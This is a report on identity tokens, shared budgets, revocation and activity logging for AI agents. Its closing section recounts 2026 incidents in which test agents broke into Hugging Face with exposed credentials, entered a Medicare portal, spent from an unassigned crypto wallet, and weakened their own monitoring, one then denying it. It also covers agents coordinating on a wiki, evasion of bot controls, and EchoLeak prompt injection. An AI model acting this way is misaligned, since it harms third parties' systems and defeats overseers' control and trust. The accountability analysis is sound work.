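Each accepted purchase is within the limit of the token used for it, yet Ana has spent $414. She presumably meant $300 in total, but a seller that knows only about its own sales can't enforce a total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) finds this gap in the Agent Identity Protocol, a proposal whose tokens carry a dollar ceiling. The protocol relies on the software running the agents to add up what they spend.

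In general, let *B* be Ana's limit and *b*ᵢ the ceiling in the *i*th token derived from hers. Narrowing the permission at each handover guarantees that

*b*ᵢ ≤ *B* for every *i*.

If *s*ᵢ is everything spent with that token, Ana needs

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ ≤ *B*.

The first condition doesn't imply the second, because the planner can start many subagents and each can buy more than once.

### What people do instead

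Early deployments often skip most of these precautions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on the subject in February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible demonstration project. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August staff post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, draws on those responses and on conversations with industry. The post contains no figures on how common each bad practice is, but the practices are well known in computer security.

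People give agents their passwords at work as well as at home. Developers give agents long-lived API keys that work for anyone who holds them, then leave the keys in configuration files and logs. Many permissions are far broader than the task requires. Some agents run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, so they can do whatever the employee can, and the company can't easily tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Better tools exist, including short-lived tokens and tokens that work only for the software that holds a matching private key. But Fisher and Galluzzo think consumers will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

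Asking a person to approve each step is a poor substitute for precise permissions when an agent makes many changes quickly. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of changes within seconds. Nobody can properly consider that many approval requests, so the analyst would soon start clicking "allow" by reflex. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login notifications until an exhausted user accepts one. Agents add another risk, because the mechanism that lets them ask users questions can also be used to ask for a password.

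South suggests that users approve a policy in advance, such as a budget and a list of permitted targets, and that the system interrupt them only for unusual actions. This would make each approval more meaningful, but one careless approval would also cover more actions.

The most important warning for advanced agents in Fisher and Galluzzo's NIST post is that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find "orphaned credentials", which are working credentials that nobody is looking after. A token limits only the authority it grants. If the rail subagent finds Ana's card number in an old email, the $80 ceiling doesn't apply to what it does with the card. The forgotten keys in configuration files and logs are therefore a weakness even when new agents have proper tokens.

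### Permission and behaviour

A token doesn't control what an agent does with the access it grants. Ana's planner could buy a non-refundable flight on the wrong date for $290, and every check would pass. A malicious instruction on a web page could lead it to do the same on purpose. South describes an agent that answers questions in a company chat channel using the chief financial officer's access. The agent is allowed to look up salaries because the officer is, but everyone in the channel will see its answer. OAuth was designed around one user's permissions, and no widely used protocol handles an agent shared by a group.

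Sometimes a user sets the right limit but the software drops it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, gives the example of a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system issues a credential that only says the agent may send mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and delivers the summary to Bob. To prevent this, the mail service must receive the restrictions on recipient and content, or other software must apply them before the request reaches it.

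A token also limits an agent only on services that check it. South and colleagues acknowledge that when the other party has to enforce the rules, its reliability becomes "a critical point of failure". An agent that operates a website as a person would, by clicking and typing, avoids the checks on the programming interface. NIST's planned project, as Booth and colleagues describe it, will start with agents inside organisations, where companies have more control, and leave the hardest cases, external agents from untrusted sources, for later.

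If a seller doesn't check the limit, Ana may still have to pay. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for what someone does on their behalf if a reasonable outsider would think the person had authorized it, even if they hadn't. It is uncertain how the doctrine applies to AI agents. South and colleagues hope that verifiable tokens will reduce the need to rely on appearances, but sellers would still have to check them.

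### Narrower tokens, shared budgets and revocation

Several proposals from 2026 try to keep authority from growing as agents delegate it. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent that delegates a task signs a new token, which must be narrower than its own. To check the new token, software works back from it to the original, confirming at each step that the signature is valid, the permission has not widened, and nobody has revoked it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that a handful of early proposals agree on narrowing but calls this a shared intuition, not a settled consensus.

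Some tokens let an agent add restrictions without contacting the issuer. One type, the macaroon, uses a keyed hash *H*, which combines a secret key and a message into a short string:

signature₀ = *H*(root key, identifier)

signatureᵢ = *H*(signatureᵢ₋₁, restriction *i*)

The planner adds the restriction "rail tickets only", calculates the next signature from the current one, and gives the subagent only the new signature. The subagent can add more restrictions in the same way. It can't remove the planner's restriction, because it would need the earlier signature, which nobody can feasibly calculate from the later one. The issuer knows the root key, so it can recalculate the whole chain and check the result. Like the signature checks in agent IDs, this part should still work well against more capable agents.

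Narrowing alone wouldn't have kept Ana's spending to $300; something outside the agents also has to track the remaining balance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has the infrastructure track limits that apply to a whole session and that the agents can't renegotiate, including limits on cost and the number of irreversible effects. Zhou and Zhang explain that checking the balance and reserving part of it must be a single indivisible step, or two agents could both claim the last $80. In Ana's case, reserving $80 for the subagent would leave the planner with $220, too little for the $290 flight.

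Failed requests make spending harder to track. If a purchase times out, the seller may or may not have completed it, so the money should stay reserved until someone finds out. Conventional software can usually repeat the request with the same reference number, so the seller can recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead respond to the timeout by buying a similar ticket elsewhere, and the reference number won't help the second seller recognise the duplicate.

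A shared balance is feasible inside one company, but between companies every seller would have to check the same ledger or take payment through the same account. A card issuer can keep such a balance for money, and payment networks are building their own schemes for agents. No obvious equivalent exists for counting the customer records an agent has read across five services.

Withdrawing authority is difficult for similar reasons. Suppose Ana changes her mind at noon on Monday. The token exchange standard does not closely link the old and new tokens, and it leaves each implementation to decide whether revoking the old one also revokes the new one. So the subagent's token might keep working until Tuesday morning. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of tokens that agents have narrowed offline. Short expiry times reduce the damage, and so does limiting how many times an agent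 can use a token, if someone counts the uses.

*AgentCap* checks for revocation at every link and never relies on an earlier result. Under VERA, an August 2026 proposal that Zhou and Zhang describe, a subagent that works for several other agents keeps its access when one of them loses its authority, as long as another independent chain still supports it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes automatically cancelling active tokens along the whole chain when an agent's reputation suddenly falls or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. That could be fast enough for agents, but it depends on a monitor recognising the problem.

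In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) go further and move most of the access decision out of the token. They object that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, while agents discover new tools and start new subagents as they work. Their system keeps a live graph of who has delegated what to whom and evaluates conditions at the time of each request, such as whether the agent is inside the company's network. This makes permissions easier to change, but services have to consult the graph. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues more generally that controls move out of an organisation's reach as its agents begin to deal with other organisations' agents.

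No form of revocation undoes what an agent has already done. The rail company may already have sold the ticket, and a recipient may already have read a confidential file.

### Wider permissions for more useful agents

The case that today's infrastructure will work for more capable agents is stronger for access tokens than for most parts of agent IDs. Least privilege, the rule that software should have only the access its task requires, doesn't depend on the software behaving well. South and colleagues argue that resource permissions constrain a model even if someone has tricked it or its goals are wrong. Ibrahim and Li also want the limits built into the system, because instructions to the model can't reliably prevent attacks. If the rail site checks the token properly, being more capable doesn't help a subagent buy a $95 ticket with it.

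It is hard to decide which permissions a task requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do. An agent is useful largely because it finds its own way to a goal, and narrow permissions may rule out the best way.

Zhou and Zhang propose a partial answer, in which the agent compares several adequate plans and looks for one that fits within its existing permissions. It might first receive limited access to search for such a plan, then request more if necessary. This should prevent some needless access. However, the agent usually draws up the plans, so the user depends on it to report honestly whether a less intrusive one exists. That brings back some of the reliance on good behaviour that least privilege was meant to avoid.

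The OpenID Foundation paper's scenarios show how agents need more permissions as they become more useful. The advertising agent needs control of a budget for a short time. An onboarding agent, which prepares a company for a new employee, works for days or weeks across the hardware, personnel and benefits systems, so it needs a lasting identity of its own. A third agent manages a city's water distribution, and its permissions must define safe reservoir levels and pressures. These scenarios are illustrations and don't measure how companies assign access, but they show why a company would give a capable agent more access for longer. South notes that an attacker who took over the onboarding agent could act across all of its systems for an extended period.

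The same permission can also become more dangerous when a more capable agent holds it. A weak agent with read access to a mailbox can summarise messages, but a stronger one might also use that access to work out how the company's security operates, find a forgotten password and decide which employee to deceive. A reviewer who judged the access harmless in 2025 would therefore have to reassess it for a more capable agent.

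Tokens are therefore likely to remain useful, with little change, for narrow tasks where a service checks every request and the worst permitted outcome is tolerable, such as Ana losing $300. An agent that runs a company's purchasing department could do serious damage without exceeding its authority, and even a perfect token would not prevent this, because each step would be permitted.

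## Activity records and what they can reconstruct

If an agent can do serious damage without exceeding its authority, someone needs to be able to find out afterwards what it did. An activity record is a log of what an agent did, when, with which tools and under whose authority. The governance case for keeping such records goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argued that managing the risks of agents requires knowing who uses them, and where, why and how. It proposed three sources for this information: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

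A monitor checks actions as they happen and need not store anything. Monitoring suits clear rules such as a spending cap, while logs help uncover harms that nobody recognises at the time. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that recruits staff for a company over a long period. Any bias might become visible only when someone compares many of its decisions, perhaps after the company has stopped using it, so some logs would have to outlast the agents they describe. The company that runs the agent can log all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service but knows more about their effects. Chan and colleagues offered all this as options for further research and did not call for immediate adoption.

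### What a record has to contain

Suppose Ana's planning agent buys the $290 flight to Lyon, but for the wrong date. A useful record would answer six questions.

| Question | What the record needs | Entry for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent instance and its software version | Ana's planner, instance 4471 |
| Under whose authority? | The person and the particular delegation | Ana, Monday's travel delegation |
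| What did it do? | The tool, the operation and the details that determined its effect | Airline site, purchase, 14 May, $290 |
| When? | The time and the order of events | Monday, 3:12 p.m. |
| With what result? | The response and any lasting change | Non-refundable ticket issued |
| Why? | What the model had read and how it reasoned | Ana's request, the fare page, the model's notes |

Proposed standards don't always require this much. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft internet standard whose seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met this minimum could show that Ana's agent had bought a flight without showing the flight's date.

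In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say investigators need the user's and developer's instructions, any outside text the model read, the output of filters and other components, and the model's written reasoning. They illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Outsiders couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Copilot's written reasoning might have settled this, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer.

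Such detailed records are intrusive, and companies may not keep them for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some customers to store nothing by default. Thirty days is enough to investigate why an agent booked the wrong flight, but probably not whether a recruiting agent is biased.

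### How a log exposes later changes

An operator with something to hide might edit its log. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable, usually by linking the entries with hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, calculates the hash of entry *i* from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents *m*:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *m*ᵢ)

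If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches its contents. If they also replace the hash, entry 41 no longer matches, so they would have to replace every later hash too. Checking software recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry, recalculate every hash from that point on, and produce a new chain with no breaks. Another party can detect this only if it holds a copy of one of the replaced hashes, as with the published roots in the Agent Name Service. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover fingerprints of sensitive content, so the operator can erase the content itself after a set period, as privacy rules may require, and still verify the chain.

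A chain of this kind protects existing entries but can't show that the software recorded every action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the software running an agent kept a hash chain about itself. The chain exposed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers introduced, whereas a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. Gaps can also be accidental. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when several processes wrote to one log at the same time, 9.66% of records disappeared without warning with two writers and 31.32% with eight.

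The remedy is a second record that the agent and its operating team don't write. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. For another email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm", but the approval server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The click is weak evidence because the agent's own software recorded it.

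Claims like this are easier to refute than to confirm. One email without an approval refutes the firm's claim, provided the list of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any unapproved email. Zhao proves that the agent's own records can never be enough, however well they are signed, because the agent could have sent another email and left it out.

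### Two tasks through one tool

Even a complete, unaltered log may not show which task an action belonged to. Suppose Ana asks one agent at work to summarise last quarter's sales for a supplier and to draft a pay proposal for the finance director. The agent does both tasks at once through the company's document store, which logs six successful actions under the names of Ana and the agent. The log contains only the first two columns below. The other two give possible explanations.

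| Time | Action | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Read sales figures | Sales summary | Sales summary |
| 10:01 | Read salary table | Pay proposal | Sales summary |
| 10:02 | Read staff list | Pay proposal | Pay proposal |
| 10:03 | Write sales summary | Sales summary | Sales summary |
| 10:04 | Write pay proposal | Pay proposal | Pay proposal |
| 10:05 | Share sales summary with supplier | Sales summary | Sales summary |

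In the worrying case, the agent looked up salaries while preparing a document for an outsider. Both explanations fit the log equally well.

Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove a general version of this in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. They assume that nothing in the log depends on which delegation an action belonged to. Two or more actions can then be divided between two delegations in at least two ways that produce the same log, so no method can recover the true division from the log. If each of two tasks accounts for at least one of *n* actions, there are 2ⁿ − 2 possible divisions, or 62 for the six lines above. An investigator could quickly dismiss most of them, but only by guessing from context.

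Engineers often use tracing, which gives a request and everything it triggers a shared number. They can't reliably use that number to identify the delegation behind a request, because one delegation can set off several unconnected chains of requests, for example when an agent retries a task later, and one chain can involve several delegations.

The theorem is close to true by definition, since it assumes that the log omits the very thing the investigator wants to know. Its practical lesson is that someone has to record the delegation when the action happens. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, which is software that sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, it does the following:

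1. It attaches a delegation identifier that it has issued or checked itself and tied to an authenticated user.
2. If one agent has passed work to another, it links the new delegation to the original.
3. It translates the tool's own command into a common verb, such as read, write, share or invoke.
4. It writes the entry, and marks the delegation as unknown if it can't find one.

The gateway doesn't read prompts or documents, and it doesn't block anything. Ordinary logs could store an identifier from the delegation token, but Mishra and Sharad argue that this isn't enough without links between delegations and control over who issues the identifiers. Their own minimum record is also limited, because the outcome of an action and the document it affected are optional fields.

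A simulation of 100,000 agents working for 10,000 users compared the gateway with methods that use traces and timing to guess which actions belong to the same delegation. Grouping by trace typically recovered 6% of a delegation's actions when agents used several tools in parallel, and 4% when agents made many retries. When agents started subagents, one guessing method left a median of 10,856 possible groupings, though the paper's text and table disagree about which method it was. By design, the gateway always leaves exactly one grouping for the actions that pass through it. The simulation therefore shows how badly guessing can fail under conditions chosen to make it fail, but gives little evidence of how a gateway would perform in a real company. In a smaller test with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes to each entry and less than a third of a millisecond to 95% of calls.

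The gateway does not record actions that bypass it. The labels may also be less informative than they look. The gateway can check that both of Ana's delegations are genuine, but an agent that holds both could presumably read the salary table under the pay proposal delegation and then put the figures in the supplier's summary.

### From a record to a judgement

An investigator usually wants to know whether an agent broke a rule and who is responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions for answering this:

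- **Action recoverability.** The record has enough detail to reconstruct each action. An entry for a database query without the query itself fails this test.
- **Lifecycle coverage.** The record includes retries, refusals and approvals. An approved email looks different if the agent had already tried to send another version and a policy check had blocked it.
- **Policy checkability.** The record contains whatever the rule refers to. If it doesn't, the answer is "undecidable", no matter how many other events the log contains.
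- **Responsibility attribution.** An investigator can follow the chain from the action back to the user, through any other agents.
- **Evidence integrity.** The record resists tampering, on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed ones.

The paper's best measurements are of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. So good records need not slow agents noticeably. But Aegis recorded only the immediate actor and its session, not the full chain of delegation.

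Two other results are less direct. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, which suggests careless engineering but doesn't measure how auditable the projects are. Another method hides statistical signals in the text that agents generate, so that an investigator without logs can tell which agent wrote what. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in ordinary tests, but only 22% to 24% after the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited a deployed system. Zhao, a co-author, later qualified the integrity scale by noting that even a signed log, its highest level, can be incomplete.

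A record is also of limited use if nobody can act on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which safeguards a reader could identify.

| Safeguard | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
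| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to contest an action | 1 | 28 |

The only clear account of contesting an action came from general work on contestable AI and did not describe a working agent. This gap matters most for people who never used the agent. If someone else's agent cancels a passenger's booking, the passenger may not know that an agent was involved, let alone which log entry to contest.

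The gap in the table is large, but a study of public documents can't show whether companies have unpublished safeguards, how common those are, or whether the published ones work. The gap may also reflect what research papers cover, since a paper about a coding agent has to explain its tools but has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The 17 other documents showed the same pattern, which is weak evidence against that explanation. However, one person did most of the classifying, and the researchers chose documents that were unusually detailed about how agents run.

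### More entries than people can read

Even a perfect log needs a reader. If *N* agents each take *a* actions a day, each action takes time *t* to review, and each reviewer works for time *T* a day, then

reviewers needed = *N* × *a* × *t* / *T*.

In the simulation by Mishra and Sharad, 100,000 agents each take between 40 and 10,000 actions per day, a range meant to stress the system, not to estimate real use. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each action and worked eight hours without a break would get through 2,880 actions a day.

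| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 4 million | 1 billion |
| Storage, at 588 bytes per entry | 2.4 gigabytes | 588 gigabytes |
| Reviewing time per day | 11,000 hours | 2.8 million hours |
| Reviewers needed | 1,400 | 347,000 |

One ordinary hard drive could hold a day's records even at the high end, but the company would need about 35 reviewers for each of its 10,000 users. Reading a random 1% of entries would reduce the low-end figure to 14 people. But if a harmful episode consisted of ten actions, the sample would have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including any of them. The reviewer would then have to recognise that action as part of a harmful episode without seeing the other nine.

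Software therefore has to select what people look at. Fixed rules can catch a payment above a limit, but an AI model is better suited to judging whether a series of ordinary actions makes sense for the task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, suggests that oversight may need AI assistance when too many agents are interacting for a human analyst to reason about.

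AI reviewers reduce the amount people have to read but don't eliminate it. A reviewer with Aegis's false-alarm rate of 1.2% would raise about 48,000 false alarms a day at the low end of the calculation. Checking them at five minutes each would occupy 500 people. The operator would be tempted to make the reviewer less sensitive, and it would then miss more real problems.

An AI reviewer's misses are hard to count, because people mostly see what it flags. To estimate them, an operator would have to plant test cases or keep checking a random sample by hand. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a reviewer can share the agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, context and evidence. The reviewer also has to read text that the agent wrote or found on the web, which may contain instructions meant to mislead it. So the people in charge come to depend on a second AI system, whose errors they may be no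 better at spotting than the agent's.

### Records of more capable agents

Much of this infrastructure should carry over easily. Times, names, delegation identifiers and hash chains work the same way however capable the agent is. So do legal duties to keep records, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. That requirement will apply from December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. However, Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. An independent record, such as the mail gateway's, should also remain useful as long as the agent can't break into the gateway or find a way around it.

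Agents could be easier to study than people in one respect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can build them to record their own activities in detail, which human employees don't do. But it also says that agents act too quickly and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Detailed records also help only if someone can interpret them.

Activity records are likely to get harder to interpret as agents improve, because coarse verbs leave out more when each action achieves more. If an agent writes and runs a program that performs a thousand operations, a gateway might record one "invoke". Automatic warnings have a similar weakness. Mishra and Sharad suggest flagging a task when it reaches new kinds of data or starts sharing things externally without fresh approval. This would catch an agent that wanders from a sales summary into the salary files, but not one that does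 harm using only its usual data and tools.

Approvals become harder to interpret too. A record can prove that the finance director approved a 4,000-line change to the purchasing software, but not that the director understood it. If only another AI system can explain what the change does, the approval is no more reliable than that explanation.

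## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing repeatedly acted on other organisations' systems without permission and without being told to. They were mostly looking for answers to tasks OpenAI had set, and they got past the restrictions meant to confine them. The worst incident was mainly the work of an unreleased model that OpenAI (2026) described as even more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol. These incidents are therefore a much harder test of identification and records than an assistant that buys the wrong item.

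### Who noticed, and how long it took

Three of the incidents have enough public dates to compare. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test of hacking ability. In June, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. From May, agents used DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, to pass answers to each other.

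Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
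| Start | About 10 July | 19 June, Australian time | 24 May |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by 12 August | A wiki moderator, in June |
| How investigators traced it to OpenAI | OpenAI followed up an alert on its own systems | OpenAI searched its old logs | Outside researchers used the edit history and network addresses |
| Time from start to tracing | About 10 days | Up to 54 days | 103 days, though OpenAI probably knew after 28 |
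| Who heard, and when | The public on 16 July, from Hugging Face; Hugging Face by 21 July, from OpenAI | Services Australia on 10 September, by email; the public on 23 September, from the prime minister | The public on 4 September, from the researchers |

Hugging Face found the intruder without help. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' logs, but nobody there connected them to the break-in until four days after Hugging Face announced it. An alert on 19 July started the investigation, and making the connection took about a day.

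OpenAI could have responded sooner, because some of its staff had noticed the behaviour and knew that agents were responsible weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to agents but let the evaluation continue. In late May, a different team had seen agents reach the internet against the rules. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing.

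Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The National (2026) asked the FBI, the White House cyber office and OpenAI whether OpenAI had told US authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and the other two had not replied when the article appeared.

The wiki's moderator began deleting the posts, and backup pages appeared in response. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would, and the posting stopped the next day. Someone at OpenAI had therefore very probably traced the agents within a month. The public learned of the episode only when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages and published a report. OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later and said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research question.

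News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI did not find the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for another 29 it knew but did not tell Australia. During those weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister but appears not to have mentioned the breach (Hashim, 2026, *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*). OpenAI later apologised and said it had wanted time to investigate so that it could give a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

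The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox that the public uses to report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, has a security centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

OpenAI disclosed a later case much faster. On 29 September, it discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June. It told the state government and Australia's signals intelligence agency after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. The agents had been no easier to identify than the one in the Medicare portal, but this time the prime minister had complained in public the week before.

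### Nineteen published cases and an unfinished search

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most were from May or June. The four most recently published cases all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

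In one incident, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". Later in October, OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring and that one had then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

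OpenAI found some cases by searching its old logs after the Hugging Face break-in. Outside researchers found many others, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). For example, the nonprofit Transluce linked OpenAI's agents to a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website. Outsiders can find only cases that leave public traces, so their findings are weak evidence of how many cases remain undiscovered.

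OpenAI said in late September that the search would take months. By early October, it had about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records to review and had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a three-month search would cost at least $45 million.

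The volume is this large because OpenAI keeps detailed records. The gateway that Mishra and Sharad designed writes 588 bytes per action, and even at a billion actions a day it would take more than 230 years to fill 50 petabytes. Those short entries would take far less computing to search, but they leave out the model's reasoning, which is the evidence in the wallet case that the agent doubted its authority.

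OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such cases on 16 September, in response to the wiki episode. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can still keep cases to itself, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. But it favours disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* that priority goes to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These are good reasons to publish a case for other researchers, but they don't cover how soon to warn the owner of an affected website.

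OpenAI released its first six reports with the framework and left out the Medicare breach, which it had known about for more than a month. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw in its portal only the day before, which may have been a reason not to disclose the breach that day, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had stayed silent for the previous month.

### Delays that identification could have shortened

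An agent ID would have helped most on the wiki. The moderator had noticed the posts and wanted them gone, but did not know which operator to complain to. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's cloud, which identify the servers' owner but not the customer using them. The agents also posted under more than 3,700 names. Some, such as "OpenAIResearcher", pointed to the right company, but anyone could have chosen them. A signed ID with a contact for complaints would have let the moderator report the problem in June, and researchers would not have had to reconstruct it in September.

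OpenAI's network software would have had to attach that ID, because agents that chose their own names had produced thousands of different names. This seems feasible for much of the traffic, because the agents were working on web lookup tasks and presumably went online by a route that OpenAI had provided.

At Hugging Face, an ID would have saved days rather than months, but those days mattered because the agents were also moving through OpenAI's internal networks between 13 and 19 July. If Hugging Face had known to call OpenAI when it announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI would have had a warning three days before its own alert. A named contact would not have helped unless Hugging Face knew the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had no trouble reaching Hugging Face once it had connected its agents to the intrusion.

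The Medicare portal case is almost the reverse. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia noticed the breach before it read OpenAI's email, and an ID in a server's log helps only if someone has a reason to look there. OpenAI's own record, which had existed since June, was the one that mattered. A named contact at the agency could have saved most of the last nine days, but would not have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI wrote.

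### Failures it could not have prevented

Better identification would not have kept these agents out. The Medicare portal had a flaw that let the agent in without an account or password, so a delegation token would have made no difference. The wiki accepted posts from almost anyone.

Hugging Face did check credentials, but the agents used ones that other people had left exposed online. OpenAI said in July that the agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the same incident. These were much like the "orphaned credentials" that Fisher and Galluzzo warned about.

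Tokens that work only with a matching private key would have made these copied credentials useless, which is a reason to adopt them. However, the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and tokens don't restrict what an agent can do through a flaw. The cryptocurrency payment is a simpler example of this limit. Nobody had delegated the wallet to the agent, but anyone who has a wallet's key can spend from it.

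OpenAI would also have difficulty labelling the agents itself. The ones that broke into Hugging Face came from an isolated test and should not have been on the internet, so OpenAI had no reason to give them an ID for use outside the test. Because an operator can label traffic only at the exits it knows about, agents that escape by other routes are the least likely to carry a label, even though they need one most.

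Afterwards, OpenAI mainly tightened containment. It blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gave agents stored copies of web pages. According to Smalley and Greig, it also said that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review. That is plausible but not very reassuring, because the alert of 27 June also reached staff, who decided that the test could continue.

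### Whether capable agents defeated the infrastructure

Sceptics can read the incidents as evidence that capable agents get around identity checks. The agents borrowed credentials. Transluce found fake accounts and ways past websites' controls against bots, and Seetharaman and colleagues reported that the agents on the wiki shared advice on masking their behaviour. None of this required hostility to people. An agent determined to finish a task treats an identity check as an obstacle, and a more capable agent will find more ways past it. If services began to require agent IDs, valid IDs would become worth stealing.

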